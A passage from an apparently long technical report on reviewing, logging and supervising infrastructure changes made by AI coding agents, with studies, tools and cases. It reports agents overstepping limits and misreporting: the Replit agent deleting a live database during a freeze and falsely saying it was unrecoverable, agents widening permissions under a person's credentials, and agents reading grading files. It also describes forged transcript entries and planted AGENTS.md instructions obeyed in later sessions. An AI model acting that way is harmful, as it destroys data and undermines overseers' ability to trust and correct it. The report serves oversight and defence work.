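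Merging NSync's patches automatically would cause the same problem. Its comparison tool treats every change as one that belongs in the files, and Yang and colleagues leave the task of distinguishing good drift from bad to future work. The remedy is to let the tool write the patch but require a person to merge it. For change 3, that person would have to reject a patch that describes the live system perfectly. To write a better one, they would need to know which folders the job reads.

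## Reviewing infrastructure changes written by agents

Suppose the retail company asks an agent to write that narrower rule. The agent reads the job's code, finds that the job needs one folder, and opens a pull request with two edits. The first changes the job's declared permission to read-only access to the new sales folder. The second renames the sales database's entry in the files from `db` to `sales_db`, to match the names around it. Applying these edits could delete the database, and the job might still be able to overwrite the payroll folder afterwards, even though both edits look harmless.

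A careful review would catch both problems. The reviewer reads the diff and the plan, runs automated rules over the plan, and works out what access it would grant and what it would destroy. The reviewer then has that exact plan applied and checks the result.

### Reading the text and the plan

The text of a change is the best evidence of what its author was trying to do, so the reviewer compares each edit with the request. The company asked for a permission change, so the database edit is immediately suspicious. The reviewer should also look for edits to the checks. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) point out in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* that if a pull request alters the automated workflow that tests it, a pass from that workflow is not independent evidence.

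The rename changes one line:

```
- resource "aws_db_instance" "db" {
+ resource "aws_db_instance" "sales_db" {
```

Because Terraform matches its files to real resources by these names, it treats the edit as one database removed and another added. In shortened form, the plan is:

```
- aws_db_instance.db
+ aws_db_instance.sales_db
~ aws_iam_role_policy.report_job

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
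```

Unless deletion protection stops it, Terraform will delete the database, including its sales records, and create an empty one. Adding a `moved` block, a few lines that tell Terraform the resource has a new name, removes the deletion from the plan.

Terraform files can include programs that run while Terraform prepares a plan, so a pull request can cause changes before anyone has approved it. The company should therefore make plans with credentials that can read the infrastructure but not change it.

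### What a plan cannot show

Some values, such as a new server's address, don't exist until the provider creates the resource, so a Terraform plan prints "(known after apply)" in their place. This is usually harmless, but when a permission rule contains such a value, Terraform may hide the whole rule. If an agent creates a storage area and a rule for it in the same pull request, the reviewer may have to approve the rule without reading it. Splitting the work into two pull requests solves this, because once the storage area exists, the plan for the rule shows its full text.

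A plan also describes only settings, so it can show that a server will run a certain script when it starts but not what the script will download. The provider may still reject the requests. If the account has reached its limit on servers, for example, Terraform gets an error partway through applying the plan.

### Policy rules

A policy rule is a short program that checks every plan for something the company has decided to forbid or question. Many teams write these rules in Rego, the language of an open-source tool called Open Policy Agent. Terraform exports the plan as structured data, and the rule searches it. This one would have stopped the rename:

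```
deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in r.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s would be deleted", [r.address])
}
```

The rule checks whether the planned actions for any Amazon database include "delete". If so, it blocks the plan and names the database. It also catches replacements, which Terraform lists as a deletion plus a creation. Unlike a person, it checks every plan equally thoroughly, even when there are hundreds in a week.

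The rule covers only what its author thought of. A plan that deleted the store of sales files would pass, because the rule checks a different type of resource. Unknown values are a less obvious gap. If a rule searches permissions for wildcards but the plan doesn't yet contain a permission's text, the search finds nothing and the rule doesn't block the plan. A careful team writes a second rule that blocks any permission whose text is unknown.

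A model asked to write the rules may also leave out conditions. In tests described in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), models translated written access policies into Rego. Where a policy limited people to their own records, the generated rule omitted that condition 60% of the time. A simple check that compared the rule with the original sentence reduced this to zero on the same data. An agent should also not be able to edit the rules used to judge its work.

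Ready-made scanners such as Checkov and Trivy come with large collections of rules, but a clean scan is weak evidence that a repair worked. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) gave three models Terraform files with a Checkov warning and asked for a minimal fix. For the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the warning disappeared in 83.3% of 96 repairs, but only 39.6% produced a valid plan. Many of the failures came from files that the test environment couldn't plan even before the repair. The researchers could compare plans for 14 repairs to real projects, and ten of these left the original weakness in place. They also found nine repairs that removed the warning but left a wildcard permission. All three models are now old, and newer ones may repair files better, but a clean scan still won't show whether a fix achieved its purpose.

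### Working out effective access and possible destruction

Effective access is what an account can do under the combination of all the rules that apply to it. On Amazon's cloud, an account can do anything that at least one rule allows, unless another rule or limit forbids it.

Suppose the agent originally made change 3 by attaching a second, unmanaged rule. The new pull request leaves the declared rule with one right, to read the new sales folder, and the plan shows this correctly. But the unmanaged rule still grants 120 rights, including the right to overwrite payroll files, so the job's effective access hasn't changed. To discover this, the reviewer has to ask the cloud provider for every rule attached to the job's account.

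The reviewer then compares that access with what the job needs. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) presents a tool, PrivLess, that does this for small cloud programs. PrivLess searches the source code for calls to cloud services, works out the smallest set of permissions those calls require, and lists any extra permissions the account has. A reviewer can do the same by hand for a short job, but this is laborious for a large one.

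When a change deletes resources, the reviewer should distinguish those Terraform can recreate from those that hold data it can't. Terraform can rebuild a deleted server from its declaration, but a database it recreates will be empty, and deleting an encryption key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. For any resource whose contents Terraform can't recreate, the reviewer should know where the backup is and whether the same change could delete it too, as happened to the ordinary backups at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club.

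### Applying the reviewed plan and checking the result

If someone approves a plan on Monday and runs an ordinary `terraform apply` on Tuesday, Terraform makes a new plan. With automatic approval turned on, it then carries out a plan that nobody has read. To avoid this, the company saves the plan as a file, reviews that file and applies it:

```
terraform plan -out=review.plan
terraform apply review.plan
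```

Terraform won't apply a saved plan file if the recorded state has changed since it made the plan. It doesn't check whether someone has since changed a resource with a command outside Terraform, so a week-old plan is riskier than an hour-old one. The file can also contain passwords in plain text, so the company should restrict who can open it.

Running another plan afterwards is a good first check, but it would miss the extra permission rule, so a direct test is better. The engineer uses the job's own account to run the report, which should work, and then tries to write a harmless test file to the payroll folder, which should fail. At this point the engineer also reads any values that the plan listed as unknown.

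### How agents' changes compare with people's

The largest study of such changes so far appeared in October. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, examined 349,156 infrastructure pull requests from 49,241 GitHub repositories, opened between January 2025 and May 2026. They sorted the authors into four groups:

- **Disclosed agents:** an agent's account opened the request, or its description carried an agent's signature.
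- **Undisclosed agents:** the request appeared to come from a person or an ordinary bot, but at least one of its saved changes contained a trace of an agent, such as a co-author line.
- **Automation bots:** a bot account opened the request and there was no trace of an agent. Most of these bots update version numbers.
- **People:** everything else, which includes anyone whose agent left no trace.

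Bots made 111,192 of the 338,377 requests (32.9%) that did not come from disclosed agents, so a study that treated all of those requests as human work would be badly wrong. The paper also gives this share as 35.8%, which leaves undisclosed agents out of the total.

Before May 2025, agents opened fewer than 100 of these requests a month. In May 2026 they opened 8,057, about 23% of that month's total, and most of the growth came from undisclosed agents.

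| Author | Requests | Median lines changed | Merge rate | Difference from people in the same repository |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | |
| Undisclosed agents | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |
| Automation bots | 111,192 | 26 | 51.8% | 29.9 points lower |

Undisclosed agents have the highest merge rate overall, but a lower rate than people within the same repository. This happens because they work mostly in repositories that accept nearly all requests. As an invented example, suppose one repository merges 95% of people's requests and 91% of agents', and another merges 70% and 66%. If people divide their requests evenly between the two and agents send 90% of theirs to the first, the overall rates are 82.5% for people and 88.5% for agents. The real data fit this explanation, since repositories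 with undisclosed agents merge 86.2% of people's requests, compared with 75.6% elsewhere.

The lower merge rate for disclosed agents is harder to explain. Maintainers (the people who look after a repository) may be stricter when they know an agent did the work, or disclosed agents may work with less guidance. Maintainers merged 86.6% of the GitHub Copilot pull requests that a developer submitted and 70.3% of those that Copilot opened itself. But developers probably discard some bad work before submitting it, so the gap doesn't prove that maintainers are prejudiced against agents.

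The most relevant figure for this report's retail company is how often agents widen permissions. Barrak and colleagues estimate that 14.2% of requests from undisclosed agents did so, compared with 9.8% from people and 9.5% from disclosed agents. A language model assigned the labels and the researchers corrected the totals using a hand-checked sample, which leaves a wide margin of error. They do not treat the difference between undisclosed agents and people as established. Widening a permission is often legitimate, since a new part of a system needs access to something. Agents did it most often when extending existing infrastructure, in 24.1% of those requests, so it is sensible to concentrate access checks there.

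The researchers also looked for "sustainability smells", signs of wasteful or poorly maintained configuration such as oversized servers and logs kept forever. They matched agents' requests with people's from the same repository and period, and compared 2,645 pairs that changed Amazon infrastructure. Agents introduced at least one smell in 10.4% of the pairs and people in 10.3%. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.83 to 1.25, so there could still be a moderate difference in either direction. For both groups, the most common smell was a Terraform state file without shared online storage, the same problem that started the trouble at DataTalks.Club. These smells concern the use and upkeep of resources, so the comparison doesn't show whether agents' changes are as secure as people's.

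Refusals reveal little about quality because maintainers often don't explain them. They gave no reason for 54.0% of the refused requests from undisclosed agents and 75.4% of those from disclosed agents. In a close reading of 60 refused agent requests, only four closures explicitly concerned agent-written work. Other requests had gone stale or been replaced by newer ones. A low merge rate therefore doesn't measure how many changes were bad, and neither people nor agents can learn much from a request closed without comment.

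### Security flaws in AI-written infrastructure code

In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) had twelve model configurations write infrastructure files for 100 tasks, then ran three security scanners on the results and on 634 files written by people. The models' files had about 3.5 times as many scanner findings per resource as human files of similar size. The ratio ranged only from 3.2 to 3.9 across the configurations, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and small open models.

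The study's main weakness is its prompts. By Shaw's count, 52 of the 100 tasks asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, so a model that complied was following instructions. Without those tasks, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times the human rate. Only 15 tasks described a function without mentioning security, too few to show what models do by default. The human files came from three public collections of production-style and reference templates, which are probably tidier than an ordinary company's files. Many findings were also minor, with 18% of those given a severity rating classed as high or critical.

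The gap was largest in files with one resource, at 4.9 times the human rate, and was no longer statistically reliable in files with 20 or more. Shaw suggests that small files also get less attention from reviewers, who are likely to skim a five-line storage definition and study a large design. That seems a good reason to run the same automated rules on every change, however short.

These results are consistent with the equal smell rates in real repositories. The two studies looked for different faults, and Shaw tested raw model answers, whereas a pull request has often been through tests, corrections and a developer's judgement.

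Results also vary between scanners. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) found that code written by Claude Opus 4 with detailed security instructions passed Trivy 92.5% of the time and Checkov 23.1% of the time. A company that says its agents' code passes a security scan therefore tells readers very little unless it names the scanner.

### Can review keep up?

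*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, but these concerns are common.

The best evidence against it comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technical chief asked engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change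 with a bug fix than with a new feature.

So output doubled without an obvious fall in quality. Human review, however, did not keep up:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of requests with no human review rose from about 11% to about 32%, so the number of unreviewed requests grew about ninefold. A typical reviewer still commented on roughly three requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

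The result may mean that much of the old human review was unnecessary, at least for ordinary code with good tests. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, since reverted changes are a poor measure of slow or hidden damage. They are an even worse measure for infrastructure, because developers revert a change when something breaks, and an overly broad permission breaks nothing. The report job with access to payroll would count as a success for as long as nobody misused that access. Deleting a database does break something, but reverting the change recreates the database without its contents.

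Evidence specific to infrastructure is older and less settled. Soualhi and Suleiman studied merged pull requests from agents in June and July 2025 that changed both a program and the infrastructure it ran on. In one dataset, 43.1% were merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author, and in the other 56.2% were, typically within about half an hour. In the first dataset, requests that included infrastructure changes were slightly more likely to get outside review than those that didn't. In the second, which had only 80 matched pairs, they were apparently less likely to. Among contributors with no special rights in a repository, 63.6% of agents' requests received a review, compared with 82.7% of people's.

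That last gap may reflect who uses agents more than how maintainers treat them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar but smaller gap, typically 8.1 percentage points, in AI developers' public repositories. Weighting the data by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people account for most of it.

Companies used to have a person review each change, but this practice is clearly not keeping up. There is still little evidence that the shortfall does serious harm. For infrastructure, the sensible response is to focus reviewers' limited attention on changes that widen access, destroy data or alter the checks, and to let automation handle more of the rest.

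### May an agent review another agent's change?

Companies already let AI review code changes and sometimes approve them. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found that 248,641 of 2.8 million agent-written pull requests had an AI review, and in 84% of those the same product had written and reviewed the change. Most of these reviews only add comments, but since September a Copilot review has been able to satisfy a repository's approval requirement, according to *GitHub Copilot Can Approve Pull Requests, Then Close Its Own Comments* (2026), an AI-generated article in Pipeline Mag. Meta's system, RADAR, approves some changes after checking the author and type of change, calculating a risk score and running an AI review (*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, 2026). PyTorch, a widely used AI library, has adopted an open-source version for its maintainers'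 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents now supersede human inspection. The low standard of human review strengthens this argument. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, people refused 13.6% of the dangerous ones, while the company's classifier blocked 89%. An agent can also read all 302 lines of a typical request at any hour and query every permission rule on an account, which people find tedious.

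Older evidence against AI reviewers is weaker than it first appears. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers merged 45.2% of agent-written pull requests reviewed only by AI, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by humans. But the share still open was also twice as large for the AI-reviewed requests, which suggests that no maintainer had taken an interest in many of them, so the reviews may have had little to do with the lower merge rate. The study also found that most AI comments on abandoned requests were trivial, though it judged this by searching for keywords, and the reviewers date from 2025.

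A more lasting objection is that a reviewing agent may share the author's blind spots. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More capable models made more similar errors. Running the same model twice still helps somewhat, since only 52.2% of the defects reported across two reviews by one model appeared in both.

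Favouritism seems to be a smaller problem. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's in 75.2% of pairs, but other models also chose Claude's in about 64% of the same pairs. When the researchers removed differences in style, Claude's preference for its own work was no longer statistically detectable. Claude mostly favoured code with explanatory notes, so there is reason to be careful about showing a reviewing agent the author's explanations. A confident comment above a wildcard permission might make the permission look justified.

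The information the reviewer receives probably matters more than the choice of model. A second model could easily miss the deletion if it reads only the text of the rename, but the plan shows the deletion directly. Wu and colleagues' tests with shell commands support this: observed effects reduced false alarms from 61.8% to 1.0%. The reviewing agent should therefore get the plan, the results of the policy rules and a list of the account's effective permissions. It also needs its own account, without permission to edit the change, the rules or the approval settings.

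That account also has to be separate from any person's. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026) summarises a paper by Adam Manji, technical lead at the start-up Bashi AI, where merging a change required a second person's approval. For 71 of 263 merges, the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account, so the rule appeared to be working even when no second person had approved the change.

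On these conditions, an agent can reasonably be the only reviewer of a change, such as a new label or a slightly larger test server, that cannot widen access, destroy data or weaken a check. The policy rules should determine which changes qualify, because an agent that classifies the risk and then approves the change could make the same mistake twice. A person should review all other changes, with the agent's findings attached. For the retail company's pull request, the engineer would only need to decide whether the company means to delete its sales database and whether the reporting job should still be able to overwrite payroll files, without having to search two edits for hidden effects.

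## Records of what was changed and by whom

Suppose the engineer's review finds the unmanaged rule that lets the reporting job overwrite the payroll folder. Before deleting it, the engineer wants to know who attached it, when, and whether anything depends on it. The rule doesn't include this information. The cloud provider's log shows that the request to attach it came from the engineer's own account while the engineer was in a meeting.

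### Account, log and provenance

Records of an agent's work come in three kinds:

- An **account** is what the agent says it did, such as the closing summary "fixed the report and its access to the new folder".
- A **log** is a list of events that some system recorded as they happened, such as a request at 14:32 to attach a permission rule.
- **Provenance** is a chain that links something that exists now to the actions and actors that produced it. Here it runs from the rule back to the request, the agent's command, the session, and the engineer's instruction to repair the job.

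A log is useful for finding out what happened at a given time, and provenance for finding out why a rule exists. People usually have to assemble provenance from several logs, and they can't link entries directly when the logs share no identifier. For example, the provider's log lists a request and an account, while the agent's session contains a command, so the engineer has to match them by time, which can go wrong if something similar happened in the same minute.

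### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze meant to prevent changes to live systems. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

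The agent correctly reported that it had deleted the data, but it also said the data could not be recovered, which was false. Nothing in its account showed which statement was true. A log of database commands would have confirmed the deletion, but the only way to find out whether the data could be recovered was to try. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statements if he had known at the time what he had since learned.

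Most of the story comes from Lemkin's posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. Masad also announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. These changes limit the damage an agent can do, but someone still has to check the agent's account of what it did.

### What each source records

The agent's **transcript** is the saved record of the model's messages, its tool calls and the text those calls returned. It is the only one of the four sources that usually includes the agent's stated reasons. But it can be ambiguous even about the agent's own calls. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that seems to send the same payment instruction twice. The transcript may show two requests and two replies whether the payment tool ran once or twice.

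The **harness log** records when each call started and ended, whether it succeeded, and who approved it. If every call has its own identifier, this log can show how many times the payment tool ran. It doesn't record what the tool's programs did while they ran.

**Operating-system tracing** fills in much of that. A program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to open a file, start another program or contact a server. A tracer records these calls for the agent and every program it starts. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a script uploads the user's private keys and then does the job the user expected. The transcript shows one successful tool call, but the trace shows a program opening the key file and connecting to an unfamiliar server.

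The **cloud provider's call log**, which also helps companies find drift, names the account behind each request that reached the provider.

| Change | Transcript | Harness log | Operating-system trace | Cloud call log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Package and startup line | the install command; the line only if the script printed it | the command, its time and any approval | the install script writing to the startup file | nothing |
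| 2. Tool connection | the edit or command that added it | the call, its time and any approval | a write to the settings file | nothing |
| 3. Wider storage permission | the command, with its wildcard | the call, its time and any approval | the cloud tool starting and contacting the provider | the new rule, under the engineer's name |
| 4. Rented server | the command and the provider's reply | the call, its time and any approval | the cloud tool starting and contacting the provider | the new server, disk and address, under the engineer's name |
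| 5. Patch | the edit and the pull request | the calls, their times and any approvals | writes to the code, and a connection to the code host | nothing |

The transcript covers all five changes in some form but can miss the startup line, which would surprise the engineer most. The trace shows that the line exists but normally not what it says. Recovering its text would take something like the copies of each changed file that YoloFS stores. No source on the laptop would record what another computer later did with the wider permission.

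The sources also differ in how easily an agent could alter them. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that operating systems keep their audit trail out of reach of the programs they audit, while coding agents write their transcripts to files that their own tools can change. When the researchers resumed sessions in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, all three treated a forged transcript entry as a message from the user.

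### Tracing agents at system level

It is hard to connect a traced system event to the request that led to it. *AgentSight*, by Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), reads the agent's decrypted exchanges with the model and records system events at the same time. It then links the two by checking whether a program descends from the agent, whether an event follows a model reply within a fraction of a second, and whether a filename or command from the reply appears in the event.

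These links fail for change 1. The new version of `node` starts the next morning, from a terminal that the engineer opened, long after the session. Two newer systems handle such delays by attaching labels to files as well as programs. Both Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, and Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, use roughly these rules:

1. A program that the agent starts inherits the agent's label.
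2. When a labelled program writes to a file, the file gets the label.
3. When another program reads that file, it gets the label too.

The install script would label the startup file, the morning's terminal would pick up the label when it read the file, and a tracer could follow the label from `node` back to the agent. AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model its own label, so it can also identify which exchange was responsible. In one test, an agent planted an instruction in `AGENTS.md`, and an agent in a later session obeyed it. AgentLoupe traced the resulting command back to the first session.

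Labels can also spread too far. Every new terminal reads the startup file, so by lunchtime nearly everything the engineer ran would have the agent's label. AgentLoupe reduces this problem by starting a new label with each independent prompt and letting users set labels to expire, but its developers haven't measured how often its links are wrong. Agent-Warden's file labels, by contrast, disappear when the machine restarts, so an engineer who shuts the laptop down overnight would lose the link.

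| System | What the tests covered | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zheng and colleagues, AgentSight | three case studies | 0.4% to 4.9%, average 2.9% |
| Cui and colleagues, Agent-Warden | rebuilt one prepared chain of events in all 30 runs on each of four set-ups | 0.2% to 3.5% |
| Bao and colleagues, AgentLoupe | traced two staged attacks to their source | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Bühler and colleagues, AgentSpy | flagged 14 of 18 attacks, with no false alarms in 32 other runs | none detected |

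The slowdowns are small enough for everyday use. AgentSpy's result is weaker evidence of this than it appears, because ten runs per condition could reveal only a large slowdown. Evidence on coverage is limited. Agent-Warden's 30 successes show that it works repeatedly on a chain its developers designed, but they are weak evidence that it would work on chains nobody anticipated.

AgentSpy's four misses were all the same attack, in which a script added a malicious address to the project's Git settings. An agent could later have sent the company's code to that address. AgentSpy raised no alarm because its rules allow writes inside the project. Even if a tracer records every write, someone still has to decide which ones matter.

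Bühler and colleagues also used AgentSpy on agents doing ordinary benchmark tasks. They examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three attempts passed every test, and judged that in 16 of them (18%) an agent had done something unrelated to the task, which the tests did not reveal. In six of the 16, all with the same DeepSeek model, the agent had read the files used to grade it. Some of the other cases are debatable, such as a web search by an agent that was checking whether citations were real.

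System traces shouldn't replace transcripts. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, collected both for 4,047 sessions and found that each revealed some attacks that were hard to detect in the other. The traces averaged about 3,500 events per session, more than anyone would read.

### Whose name is on the change

The provider's log lists the change under the engineer's name because the agent used the engineer's credentials. If someone misuses the payroll folder, the evidence will implicate the engineer, who was in a meeting when the agent widened the permission. Conversely, an engineer who had widened the permission deliberately could blame the agent.

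If the agent has its own account, the log will show which agent made a change, but the company still needs to know who set it to work. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain that can run from a user through an agent, a skill and a tool to an outside service. If one agent hands work to another, the log may show only the second. One proposed remedy is a delegation token, a signed statement of which person authorised which agent to do what. If the provider's log included the token, the entry for change 3 could show both the agent and the engineer. But the token covers only the authorisation, so it won't show which retry or handoff led to the change.

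With **signed build records**, the service that builds a software package signs a statement of which source code and steps it used. For the PDF tool, such a record could lead the engineer to the source of the install script. It wouldn't show who installed the tool on the laptop, and a script with a valid signature can still be harmful. Nian and colleagues cite Sigstore, a widely used signing system, as evidence that signing can work across a software ecosystem, and suggest applying the same approach to agents' actions.

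**Logs that the agent can't edit** protect the evidence itself. A common method is a hash chain. Each entry *eᵢ* gets a short fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *eᵢ*)

If someone alters entry 40 of 100, fingerprints 40 to 100 no longer match. An agent that could write to the whole file could recalculate all 61, so the company has to keep the latest fingerprint somewhere else or have a separate service sign the entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain as the outside record. The added delay is not a serious obstacle. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis checked each tool call against a policy and produced signed, chained records with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes at least a second to reply.

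An intact log may still be incomplete, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no gap in the chain. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) recommends comparing the agent's log with a record the agent doesn't write, and checking each for events missing from the other. If the provider's log shows two new servers and the agent's log shows one, either the agent's log is missing an entry or somebody else created a server.

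Zhao and colleagues also distinguish a recorded click from an authorisation. In an invented case, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server that issues permissions lacks the matching approval that the firm's policy requires. If that server's records are complete, this email disproves the claim. For another email, the server's records are lost, so nobody can tell whether it complied. Similarly, for change 3, a harness log may show that the engineer once clicked "Yes, and don't ask again", but this isn't evidence that the engineer agreed to open the payroll folder.

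### What rules and standards require

The EU AI Act sets the clearest legal duties. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

Neither duty applies yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted to postpone the high-risk obligations (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026), and the Council gave its final approval the same month. The obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

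Many agents will fall outside the EU AI Act's record-keeping rules for high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, which depends on their intended use. An agent that helps decide who gets into a university could be high-risk, but one that repairs a retailer's sales report probably wouldn't be. Zhao and colleagues add that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a company could comply and still be unable to show who widened a permission.

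SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency NIST, already covers configuration management. Its controls include keeping an approved baseline, controlling changes to it and maintaining an inventory of components. These controls suit an agent-built environment well, and in August 2025 NIST published a concept paper on adapting the catalogue to AI, including agents. NIST's newer draft on AI documentation is less useful here because, according to Zhao and colleagues, it covers datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work.

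A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is more specific, though it creates no legal duty. It requires tamper-evident audit records and does not treat a confirmation in an agent's interface as authorisation by itself. But its minimum record includes the action without the details that determine its effect, so a log could meet the minimum by recording that the agent changed a storage permission, without mentioning `sales-store/*`.

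*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that developers of agents build the logging, that organisations using the agents protect and monitor the logs, and that whoever coordinates several agents keep their records consistent.

### A complete log of 10,000 calls

Suppose an agent works for the retail company for a month and makes 10,000 tool calls. A perfect log lists every call and everything it changed. Does the engineer know the system's state?

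The log alone can't establish the current configuration, even in principle, because it records changes but not the starting state. If the reporting job could already read the payroll folder before the month began, the log would have no entry for that access. Changes by colleagues and other agents would be missing too.

If the records also included a full snapshot from the first day and everyone else's changes, a program could work out the current state by replaying them. But the engineer wouldn't know that state until somebody did the replay. Call 2,000 might widen the job's permission, call 6,000 might narrow it, and call 9,000 might attach a second rule that widens it again. Anyone who stopped reading at call 6,000 would wrongly believe the problem was solved.

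Reading a log of 10,000 entries at five seconds each would take almost 14 hours, and most of the entries would be irrelevant. *AgentTracer* (2026) tested a tool for tracing attacks, using five months of Codex logs as background. Ordinary calls outnumbered those belonging to an attack by about 3,000 to one. At that ratio, about three of the 10,000 entries would be relevant.

The engineer could search the log instead of reading it. Searching works well for a specific question, such as who attached a particular rule, but it won't bring up a user account that the engineer has no reason to suspect exists. Searching is also a slow way to learn what is true now. To find out whether the reporting job can overwrite the payroll folder today, the engineer can ask the cloud provider for the job's current permissions. If it can, the log can show which call attached the rule and what the agent was doing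 at the time.

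## Making an agent-built environment legible to its supervisor

The log of 10,000 calls holds most of the answers the engineer needs, but the engineer can't find them in it before the next report is due. An agent-built environment is *legible* to its supervisor if the supervisor can correctly say, in the time available, what exists, what changed, what it can reach and what depends on it.

### Legibility as something to test

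This definition allows a fairly simple test. Someone other than the supervisor inspects the system directly and writes a set of questions with their true answers. The supervisor then answers the questions within a time limit, using only what they would normally see, and rates their confidence in each answer. The results are the share of correct answers, the time taken and the *overconfidence gap*, which is average confidence minus the share correct. A supervisor who is 85% confident on average and gets 14 of 20 questions right (70%) has a gap of 15 percentage points.

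For the reporting example, the questions might include these:

| Kind of question | Question | True answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What exists? | How many servers is the company renting? | one more than its files declare |
| What changed? | Which version of `node` will start tomorrow? | the one that came with the PDF tool |
| What can it reach? | How many folders can the reporting job overwrite? | all 60 |
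| What depends on it? | Does the nightly report need the new database connection? | no |

The correct answers have to come from the system itself. If the supervisor's display leaves out the rented server, someone who reads the display perfectly will still get the first question wrong. The score also depends on who is answering and how much time they have. An experienced cloud engineer with an hour might answer all four questions from raw settings that a colleague could not make sense of in five minutes.

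A company can be transparent and log everything without making its systems legible. An engineer with access to every log and settings file might still not know whether a job can overwrite payroll files. Explanations of why the model chose an action don't help much either, because an engineer could understand exactly why the agent typed a wildcard without knowing that a server is running.

Two studies from 2026 come close to this test. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) showed eight people two recorded agent runs, one in a new display and one in an existing one, and asked 14 or 15 questions about each. With the new display, people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%. Both displays offered the same categories of information, so the improvement came from the layout. However, one score of 50% with the old display accounts for part of the difference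 in accuracy. The questions were also about the record of the agent's work, so the study can't show whether people understood the resulting system.

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, did ask about the state of real applications. Their display, TaskVM, shows the value the user wants, the facts the agent must leave alone and the value the application currently holds. If a user postpones a briefing by a day, for example, the calendar entry and the announcement should change, but the flight booking shouldn't. The researchers had 37 people supervise agent work using both TaskVM and a chat window. They replayed recorded work so that the agent's performance would be the same in both.

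At certain points, participants answered three questions about what had changed and what should stay fixed. They were about 70% confident with either display, but got all three right 45.0% of the time with the chat window and 57.1% with TaskVM. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore fell from 25.8 to 13.2 points. There were only 20 and 21 sets of answers, respectively, and the difference in accuracy isn't statistically reliable. Trust did rise reliably, from 4.4 with the chat window to 5.5 with TaskVM on a seven-point scale. The agent behaved identically in both conditions, so a display can make people trust an agent more without any improvement in its behavior.

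### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

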